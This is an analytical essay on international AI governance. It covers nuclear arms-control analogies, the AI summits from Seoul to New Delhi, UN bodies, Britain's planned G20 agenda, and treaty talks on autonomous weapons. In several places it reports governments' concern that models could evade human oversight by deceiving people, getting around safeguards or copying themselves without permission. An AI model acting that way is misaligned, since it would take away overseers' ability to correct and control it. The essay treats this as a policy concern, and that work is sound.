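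Cold War inspectors did not have to catch every violation, because a few hidden missiles mattered little when each side had thousands. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, considered verification effective if the United States could discover a militarily important violation in time to respond. How much hidden AI would matter depends on how large an advantage one expects AI to give. A government that expects the leading country in AI to dominate the world, as many in Washington do, will worry about a lead of a few months and demand almost perfect inspection. The most alarming descriptions of AI may therefore make a treaty seem both more necessary and harder to accept.

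### Anticipatory arms control

Shaw and colleagues propose "anticipatory" arms control, which means agreeing on restraint before there is anything to count and before a technology takes forms that are military or hard to restrict. They argue that companies' decisions, such as when to release a model, can now change the risk from biological or nuclear weapons faster than states can write rules. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that companies may be the first to notice a dangerous ability, but weapons experts are needed to judge how much it matters.

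In April 2026 that center brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The organizers then issued seven principles, which Arms Control Today reported in its July/August issue:

1. AI must protect human survival.
2. Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control.
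3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to manage risks in advance.
5. People who use AI for monitoring and verification must do so responsibly and ethically.
6. AI governance must include the whole world.
7. AI must not help people spread disinformation or attack nuclear and biological facilities.

The second and seventh principles are fairly specific. The others specify almost nothing, and a company could accept the first without changing anything it does. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) state in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions. The principles do not commit the governments and companies whose staff attended. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several states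 support further meetings, and the next one will be in April 2027.

States have sometimes given up weapons before deploying them. In 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. In both cases the armed forces could do without the weapon, and it had little civilian use. The biologists who agreed to limit recombinant DNA research in 1975 are a better parallel in one way, because they were restraining useful research. But many of them depended on public grants, and the US government soon made their recommendations a condition of funding. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who may reward the company that goes ahead.

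### Whether the comparison is worth making

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear model does harm because it suggests a single weapon, a few owners and a clear moment of use, whereas AI is a general technology that millions of people use for ordinary work. They would rather improve bodies that already oversee particular uses, citing the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. This seems right for most AI, such as a bank's loan software, which does not need arms-control inspections. It is less convincing for the most capable models, whose dangers are not confined to one industry. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they deny that other AI would.

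The comparison can also encourage the wrong behavior. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack may bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. An official who hears that AI is like the bomb may think of the Manhattan Project before the NPT, as a congressional commission did in 2024 when it recommended a similar project for AI.

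Defenders of the comparison reply that they are not offering a treaty text. Hatz finds that scholars also use nuclear history to describe rivalry precisely, to learn which approaches fail, and to make bold proposals thinkable. On this view, learning that the IAEA would not work as a model for AI is useful. However, Hatz reviewed only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the sample of 43 was unlikely to include people who consider the comparison useless.

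Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. That record is good evidence that hostility alone does not prevent an agreement, but it doesn't show that inspectors could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, which is an engineering question. CISAC draws a more modest lesson from the almost two decades between the first American proposal and the treaties of the 1960s. Early talks that seem hopeless let officials and technical experts from rival countries get to know one another, which helps when a chance for agreement comes.

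The nuclear model may suit some kinds of AI better than others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reserves it for AI that could do broad and serious harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. A frontier training run that uses 100,000 chips meets these conditions, but a copied model running on a few servers does not, however dangerous it is. For that kind of AI, Vermeer suggests looking to the rules for genetic engineering instead.

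## How the AI summits changed after Bletchley, and the demand for wider participation

Many governments outside the leading AI powers suspect that rules for AI will be as unequal as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few of them have a frontier developer to restrain. They argue that safety talks among a handful of rich countries could make a temporary lead permanent, that the most urgent danger is missing out on AI's benefits, and that every state should have a say in the rules.

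Many states have had no say so far. In September 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had set up examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

### What governments outside the leading group want

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, met in Havana in September 2023, two months before Bletchley. Together with China, its members rejected "technological monopolies" and said states that dominate digital technology should not use their position to hold back the development of others. They were talking about technology in general, but their complaint fits frontier AI well.

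Brazil has asked most clearly for universal membership. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the General Assembly in 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge," and he called for intergovernmental rule-making in which every state has a seat. Governments would make the decisions, and companies could advise them.

India has put more weight on access to AI than on who writes the rules. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, he said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. India hosted the summit a year later, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that everyone had accepted the idea of "democratising" AI resources so that the technology could "reach everyone in society," according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

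Some African governments worry about the terms on which AI will reach them. The Stimson Center reports that at the Security Council's debate in September 2025, Algeria warned against making Africa a "lab rat" for new technologies, and Somalia, like Guyana, spoke of "digital colonialism." Cheaper access would not answer that objection, since a country can have plenty of AI without controlling it. Kenya, however, has treated safety talks as more than a matter for rich countries. It signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and its name is on the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

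China, itself a leading AI power, makes the same case. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that asserted every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. A rule against such obstruction would undermine American chip controls, so China has its own reasons to support one.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a closed discussion among specialists, some of whom said the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. They pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing free models than by diplomacy. The United States has also been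 gathering partners, and in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favor of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. A government that wants its own say gains little if it has to choose between two groups, each centered on a country that makes the technology.

The argument that safety rules can lock in an advantage is strongest when the rules limit how much of a resource countries can have. A treaty that capped the number of advanced chips in each country at current levels would preserve the American lead. Sharing test results or incident reports would not have that effect, and countries without their own testing laboratories might gain the most from such sharing.

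### The texts from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The table compares the main text of each summit. For Seoul it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signatories than the leaders' declaration.

| Summit | Words for severe harm | Main commitments | Signatories | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks," including a model's ability to "evade human oversight" | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley |
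| Paris, February 2025 | None; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and the United Kingdom refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; "potential security aspects" deserve more study | Take note of voluntary projects on access, skills, science and trust | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency on an early list | About 30 of the participating countries were not on that list |

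The ministers in Seoul described catastrophic dangers more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. According to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of their statement, they named two abilities that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to determine how capable a model could become before it posed severe risks without extra safeguards. According to the UK government, sixteen AI companies, including one from China, promised to set their own thresholds.

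The plan applied to "commercially or publicly available" models, so a system an army built for itself would not be covered. The governments had also set themselves a deadline, but the joint statement from their Paris meeting nine months later contained no thresholds. It praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists labor markets, the environment and coordination in international governance among the Paris statement's priorities. The signatories came closest to naming a particular danger when they promised to keep addressing the risks to reliable information. China, which had not signed in Seoul, signed the Paris statement.

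The New Delhi declaration dropped even the milder vocabulary. Its text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk," "safety" or "governance." On security, the signatories recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures." They also "took note" of a charter on spreading AI, a collection of successful uses and several other projects, nearly all of which they labeled voluntary.

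The diplomats had settled this wording before the summit began, so the speeches and panels in New Delhi did little to shape it. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to delegations on February 10, is almost identical to the final text, apart from a blank for the signatories. The declaration still appeared a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), perhaps because India was collecting endorsements.

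A wide range of governments signed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Ukraine, Israel and Cuba, and later counts reached 91 or 92 endorsers. But the embassy's list included only 12 of Africa's 54 countries, a modest result for a summit devoted to inclusion. Nigeria, South Africa, Algeria and Somalia were not on it. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that about 118 countries took part, so some of the missing governments may not have attended.

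### Why two governments refused in Paris

The United States gave no formal reasons for its refusal, and the Law Gazette concluded that the two refusals were apparently made for opposite reasons. Vice President Vance's speech that day is the best guide to American thinking. According to BusinessCloud, he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." The Paris statement was not binding, but it endorsed international governance of AI, which the administration opposed in principle.

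Britain objected that the text did too little. Downing Street said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Few observers found this satisfying. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trading partners than a change of policy. Downing Street denied that it was following the US.

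Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris text is hard to accept as its only one. A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention global governance or national security, the two subjects on which it had found the Paris text inadequate. One difference was that the United States, which had not signed in Paris, also signed in New Delhi.

The American reversal has a simpler explanation. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI, but the declaration did not propose any. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the signature as showing some openness to voluntary cooperation. It also describes how the Americans offered other countries chips, cloud services and models as a route to "strategic autonomy," along with new ways to finance the purchases. Signing a declaration about spreading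 AI around the world suited that sales campaign.

### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The international network of such institutes, which governments had agreed in Seoul to build, dropped "safety" from its name that December.

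The new names reflect politics more than changes in the work. In May 2026 the American center signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The British institute, which dropped "safety" from its name, stopped studying bias but kept studying loss of control. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," while stressing that this was highly uncertain. That warning is stronger than anything in the three summit texts.

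### The General Assembly's route

Governments that wanted a forum with universal membership could turn to the UN General Assembly instead of the summits. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with over 140 co-sponsors. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

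That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025, the Assembly set up both by consensus in resolution 79/325. The panel summarizes evidence, and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, scientists and campaigners discuss cooperation, with the stated aim of helping AI serve development and "closing the digital divides between and within countries" (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*).

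The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. In February 2026 it approved the 40 scientists and other experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach. A majority was enough to appoint the members over American objections, but the Assembly could not make the US government take the panel's findings seriously.

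Both 2024 resolutions, the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. Leaders dealt with military uses in a separate part of the Pact for the Future, to which the Global Digital Compact is attached, and asked states only to keep assessing the risks. Detailed talks on military AI take place elsewhere, such as at the REAIM summits. The separation probably made consensus easier, since the major military powers had less to protect. But it means that a country worried about an AI-assisted strike on its territory cannot have that concern addressed in the one AI forum where it has an equal seat.

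### What the Geneva session produced

The Dialogue first met on July 6 and 7, 2026, in Geneva. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, which included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level. Its representative talked about adoption and economic growth, while the EU representative warned of a race to the bottom.

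The organizers had spent six months collecting over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This is the best evidence that the demand for development is more than rhetoric from a few vocal delegations, although the ranking combines governments with very different needs. It also doesn't show that governments dismissed safety, because a state needs trained people and computers to test a model as well as to build one. The co-chairs' summary calls for the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI."

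The session produced that summary and a date for the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, but nobody negotiated a declaration. The South Centre (2026), a research organization that developing countries set up, had asked for financing and measurable progress, and the session delivered neither. Even so, some of the specialists whom Tanner and colleagues heard thought it was the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, so the Dialogue could end in New York.

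### Did catastrophic wording narrow the coalition?

The simplest reading is that talk of catastrophe discouraged countries from signing. Governments accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, "severe" in Seoul and no comparable term in Paris or New Delhi, while the number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi.

These totals are misleading because each host decided whom to invite, and the rise in signatures reflects longer guest lists at least as much as softer language. Every government that attended Bletchley accepted the declaration, but Britain had chosen a small group that was likely to agree, so this does not prove that the wording was popular. In New Delhi, about three-quarters of the participating countries were on the early list of endorsers, although endorsing the text required almost nothing of them.

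China's record also counts against the idea that strong wording was the obstacle. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley in 2023, stayed out of the Seoul texts, and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. If the wording had been the problem, it should have refused at Bletchley. The leaders who signed the separate Seoul declaration promised to "protect and promote democratic values," and China may have objected more to joining that group than to how the danger was described.

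The Biden administration's actions provide some evidence on the other side. In the spring of 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution that mostly concerned development and human rights, and two months later it signed the Seoul statement about chemical weapons and models that evade control. Since the same government backed both texts, the difference came from the forum. American diplomats evidently thought that a text about benefits would win over the whole Assembly. They may have been right, but nobody put the Seoul wording to the Assembly's 193 countries, so we don't know whether they would have accepted it.

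### Would the texts have changed anyway?

The rival explanation is that elections and commercial interest changed the language. Donald Trump's election clearly explains why the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. American business welcomed the new approach. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits that had focused on safety.

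But the shift had started earlier. In Seoul, leaders were already calling the next summit, in France, the "AI Action Summit", so "safety" was gone from the title almost six months before Trump won. They had also made innovation and inclusivity equal goals alongside safety. France and India, whose leaders did not change during these years, both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, where Britain drafted the text, but left it out when they hosted their own summits.

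Commercial interest fits those two cases better than elections do. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and India's summit brought pledges of around $200 billion. A host trying to attract investors has little reason to mention the risk of mass death in the closing statement. India also wanted to lead the developing countries, which cared more about access to AI, so it had a diplomatic reason as well as an economic one to leave that risk out.

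France's later behavior suggests that events can outweigh these interests. In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the same president's government convened a Security Council meeting on loss of human control. France still had an AI industry to promote, but the evidence had changed, and perhaps so had the audience, since a Security Council meeting is not a venue for attracting investors.

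On balance, the host's aims explain the wording of the summit texts better than either a backlash against catastrophic language or a change of government. The Group of Twenty (G20) offers a partial test of this explanation. In *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) found that nine years of G20 documents on AI were consistently cooperative, whichever country presided. If hosts had complete freedom, the tone should have varied more. A standing group with the same members every year probably limits what a host can do, whereas the AI summits started almost from scratch each time.

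### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to put control of AI at the top of its agenda. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

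1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has put loss of control first without using the word "catastrophe," and he told the committee that it was not "all doom." The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). At the pace he described, the systems that worry him might exist before then.

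Fifteen of the G20's 19 member countries accepted the Bletchley wording in 2023, and the other four (Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) did not attend. G20 members are more likely to object to the remedy than to that wording. In September 2026, under the American presidency, all the members said they preferred using existing regulators to creating new ones for AI (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Britain could try to adapt its plan to that preference, since an existing agency can hire independent experts. It would be harder to persuade Washington that other governments should have a say in whether an American company is managing its risks.

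The plan also offers little to the governments that ranked capacity-building first in Geneva. Burnham said other countries could draw on the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help them test models, but the four guardrails include no promise of computing power, money or a larger part in writing the standards. India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union all belong to the G20, which works by consensus. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*, from a South African research institute, advises Britain to act as a broker "by invitation, not imposition," and to start investing in those relationships now. Some of these G20 members may think Britain should consult them before drafting a standard to present in Miami.

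## How talk of catastrophe has affected negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

The AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue leave military AI to other forums. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva, military AI in general at the REAIM summits, and AI in nuclear command mainly at the General Assembly. Supporters of limits describe the danger differently in each forum, and human extinction seldom comes up in any of them. The table shows where each process stood in early December 2026.

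| Process | Main danger, according to supporters of limits | Participation | Scope | Legal force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Machines kill civilians unlawfully or decide who dies | All 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China | Conventional weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Undecided; drafting runs to 2028 | None agreed |
| REAIM | Armed forces use AI carelessly | 35 governments at the latest summit, without the United States or China | Most military uses of AI | Voluntary | None |
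| General Assembly resolution on nuclear command | An AI error leads to nuclear war | 118 votes in favor, none from a nuclear-armed state | Nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | None, though it urges states to publish their policies |

It is unclear whether alarming language drives powerful states away. The nuclear case has the most alarming language and no support from nuclear-armed states, but the REAIM summits used much milder language and also lost the support of the United States and China.

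### Competing descriptions of autonomous weapons

Most campaigners describe autonomous weapons as a humanitarian problem. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and to refrain from an attack that would probably harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. A machine might misidentify a farmer's shovel as a rifle, or fail to detect that a soldier is surrendering. Campaigners also appeal to human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told governments in 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. He also worried that nobody would be held responsible if a machine killed someone unlawfully.

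Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees small autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction. Killing 10,000 people with rifles takes many people willing to shoot, but a few people could launch 10,000 armed drones that find their own targets. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognize the faces of students and politicians and kill them. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, replied that the film's plot required several unlikely things at once: governments mass-producing such drones, terrorists getting hold of them, and nobody having a working defense.

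Others see autonomous weapons as a step toward loss of control. Two armies' systems might react to each other faster than any commander could intervene, turning a false alarm into a battle. People who fear superintelligence add that by building these weapons, armies would be arming it in advance.

These descriptions lead to different treaties. A humanitarian treaty would restrict what autonomous weapons may attack, where, and for how long. If governments saw them as weapons of mass destruction, they wouldn't tolerate even a small hidden stock, so they would want to ban production and send inspectors. The 1997 treaty banning landmines relies mostly on countries' own annual reports, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent staff of inspectors. Inspection would be very hard for autonomous weapons, since a software update can turn a drone that waits for a human's approval into one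 that doesn't. Campaigners who persuade governments to treat autonomous weapons like chemical weapons may therefore also lead them to demand inspections that may not be feasible.

### Which arguments suit a ban

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer studied which arguments are most likely to lead to a ban. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they warned against relying on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. If the software improves, that argument gets weaker, and if machines ever become more accurate at this than soldiers, it becomes an argument for using them.

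Governments that oppose a ban already make that argument. In 2018 the United States submitted a paper to the CCW on the possible humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. In September 2026 Russia told the other parties that it saw big advantages in such weapons, which could "significantly reduce the negative impact of their use," according to the UN's machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

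Rosert and Sauer preferred the argument from dignity because it doesn't depend on error rates. If it is wrong to let an algorithm choose which people to kill, it is wrong however accurately the algorithm chooses, and whether those people are soldiers or civilians. But some philosophers doubt that a person killed by artillery dies with any more dignity than one killed by an autonomous weapon. The argument also has little bearing on a machine that attacks only radars or other drones. And a general can reject it without disputing any facts, which makes it hard to persuade a government that wants the weapons.

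In a later article, *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns could point to a particular object and, for mines and cluster munitions, to maimed survivors. But autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon. They concluded that campaigners should not simply copy the earlier strategy, and that requiring human control made more sense than banning a category of weapon.

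### How science fiction narrowed the subject

The name "killer robots" brought the campaign much attention, and newspapers often illustrated their stories with the skeletal robot from the *Terminator* films. Critics usually object that this imagery lets governments say the weapons do not exist yet. Russia did so in 2017, when it told the CCW's experts that the main problem with the discussion was the lack of working examples. For years the British armed forces called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction," and Britain said it had no plans to build one.

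In 2018, China proposed counting a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it had several features at once. Two of these were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could learn by itself until it exceeded human expectations. China then said it favored a ban on using such weapons. The ban would not have constrained China, since no sensible army wants a weapon that it can't switch off. Meanwhile, Israel had since the 1990s been selling the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, without asking an operator.

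China defined autonomous weapons by loss of control, which left out every weapon that armies owned. This is the clearest case in these talks of a description affecting which weapons are covered. The imagery of machines out of control may not have been the cause, because a government that wants to keep its weapons will look for a narrow definition anyway. But it made the narrow definition sound natural, since the public already pictured something out of a film.

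### The road to the September 2026 text

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons. At the 2021 review conference most parties wanted to go further, but the conference could not reach consensus on negotiating a treaty. The United States suggested a non-binding code of conduct.

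UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant," which is the language of dignity rather than catastrophe, when he asked states in July 2023 to conclude a treaty on them by 2026. He repeated the request that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Diplomats were still citing the appeal two years later, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

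CCW parties responded in November 2023 with a weaker mandate. The experts were to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," which left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft that delegates revised over two and a half years, during 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. As the last year of talks began in March 2026, he warned that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, for Reuters).

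The group agreed on its final text during the night of September 4. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining the weapons and their use. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result." He told the parties that it covers these subjects:

- what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- how the laws of war apply
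- human judgment and control, and how commanders exercise them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its likely effects
- responsibility and accountability

The list reflects the humanitarian frame. All five subjects concern lawful conduct in war, and none concerns verification, mass killing by terrorists, the spread of the weapons to other countries or AI escaping control.

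Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, said the text fell well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that campaigners blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for weakening the text, and that they saw the omission of weapons designed to strike people directly as a major gap. That gap would matter a lot to Rosert and Sauer, because machines that target people are central to the argument from dignity.

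### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for a treaty had been growing. In 2025, 42 states declared that the experts' draft was ready for negotiations. The Brazil-led group included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain, according to the British campaign organization Article 36. NATO members therefore disagreed about a treaty despite facing the same rivals.

The conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on November 21. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, campaigners published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, their count of supporters. Some of the 98 were only open to negotiating an instrument and had not promised to sign one.

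The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. In September, it had said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Either country could have blocked any agreement, so the parties settled for "elaborating" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and deciding its legal force at the end.

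Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, defended the result. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reprints a Swiss foreign ministry statement calling it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament." The Swiss pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. They had wanted more themselves, and a year earlier Switzerland (2025) had told the General Assembly's First Committee that it supported opening negotiations once the experts had finished.

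The International Committee of the Red Cross was more critical, regretting in a statement at the end of the conference that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

The Swiss are right that the task has changed, since the experts spent three years on "elements" and now have to write an instrument. The main weakness, as the Red Cross has pointed out, is that the United States or Russia can wait until 2028, see what the others have drafted, and then refuse to make it binding. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Guterres's deadline will pass at the end of December 2026 with no treaty under negotiation.

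The scope is narrow too. Software that recommends targets for people to approve, as Maven reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab, does not count as an autonomous weapon, even if they approve almost every target. Switzerland told the First Committee that autonomous weapons raise problems beyond the laws of war and call for a broader discussion of peace and security. For example, two armies' drones could set off a battle that neither side wanted, even if both sides obeyed the laws of war throughout.

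### Consensus, military interest and the humanitarian frame

The consensus rule allowed two countries to block a majority, and they had a military incentive to do so. Autonomous weapons are far more useful to armed forces than the blinding lasers that CCW parties banned by consensus in 1995. A drone that can finish an attack by itself still works when the enemy jams its radio link, and an army short of soldiers can deploy more autonomous weapons than it has operators.

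American policy supports this explanation. The Biden administration often spoke about the risks of AI, and the Trump administration prefers to speak about dominance, but both opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The humanitarian frame probably helped keep everyone in the talks. Russia, China and the United States all accept the laws of war in principle, so they could discuss how those laws apply without admitting that their programs threaten humanity. Russia praised the CCW as the best possible forum, partly out of self-interest, since it has a veto there.

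Supporters could leave the current talks and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. Such a treaty might be less attractive now. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion, even though landmines still maim civilians. If fear of a neighbor can lead governments to leave an existing humanitarian ban, it will also make some reluctant to sign a new one.

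The General Assembly has been cautious about taking over talks on autonomous weapons from the experts in Geneva. Its 2025 resolution on the subject encouraged states to hold further exchanges but did not call for negotiations, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots. The resolution's sponsors did not want to pre-empt the experts.

### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to cover military uses of AI that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) leaves out, such as logistics, intelligence and planning. The word "responsible" implies that armed forces will use AI and should use it well. The main remedies discussed at the summits are testing, training and clear lines of command.

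At the first summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to review the legality of AI weapons, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most serious uses. Armed forces should also be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. This measure addresses loss of control, though the declaration presents it as ordinary engineering.

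| Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, final version of November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

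Russia endorsed none of these texts, and the Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first summit.

The call to action from The Hague was very general. The Seoul text was more detailed and included a sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China accepted the first text but not the second. In A Coruña, Spain, the United States did not sign either, although the 20 principles were voluntary and fairly modest. They included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine signed. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict their own options while Russia and China moved quickly.

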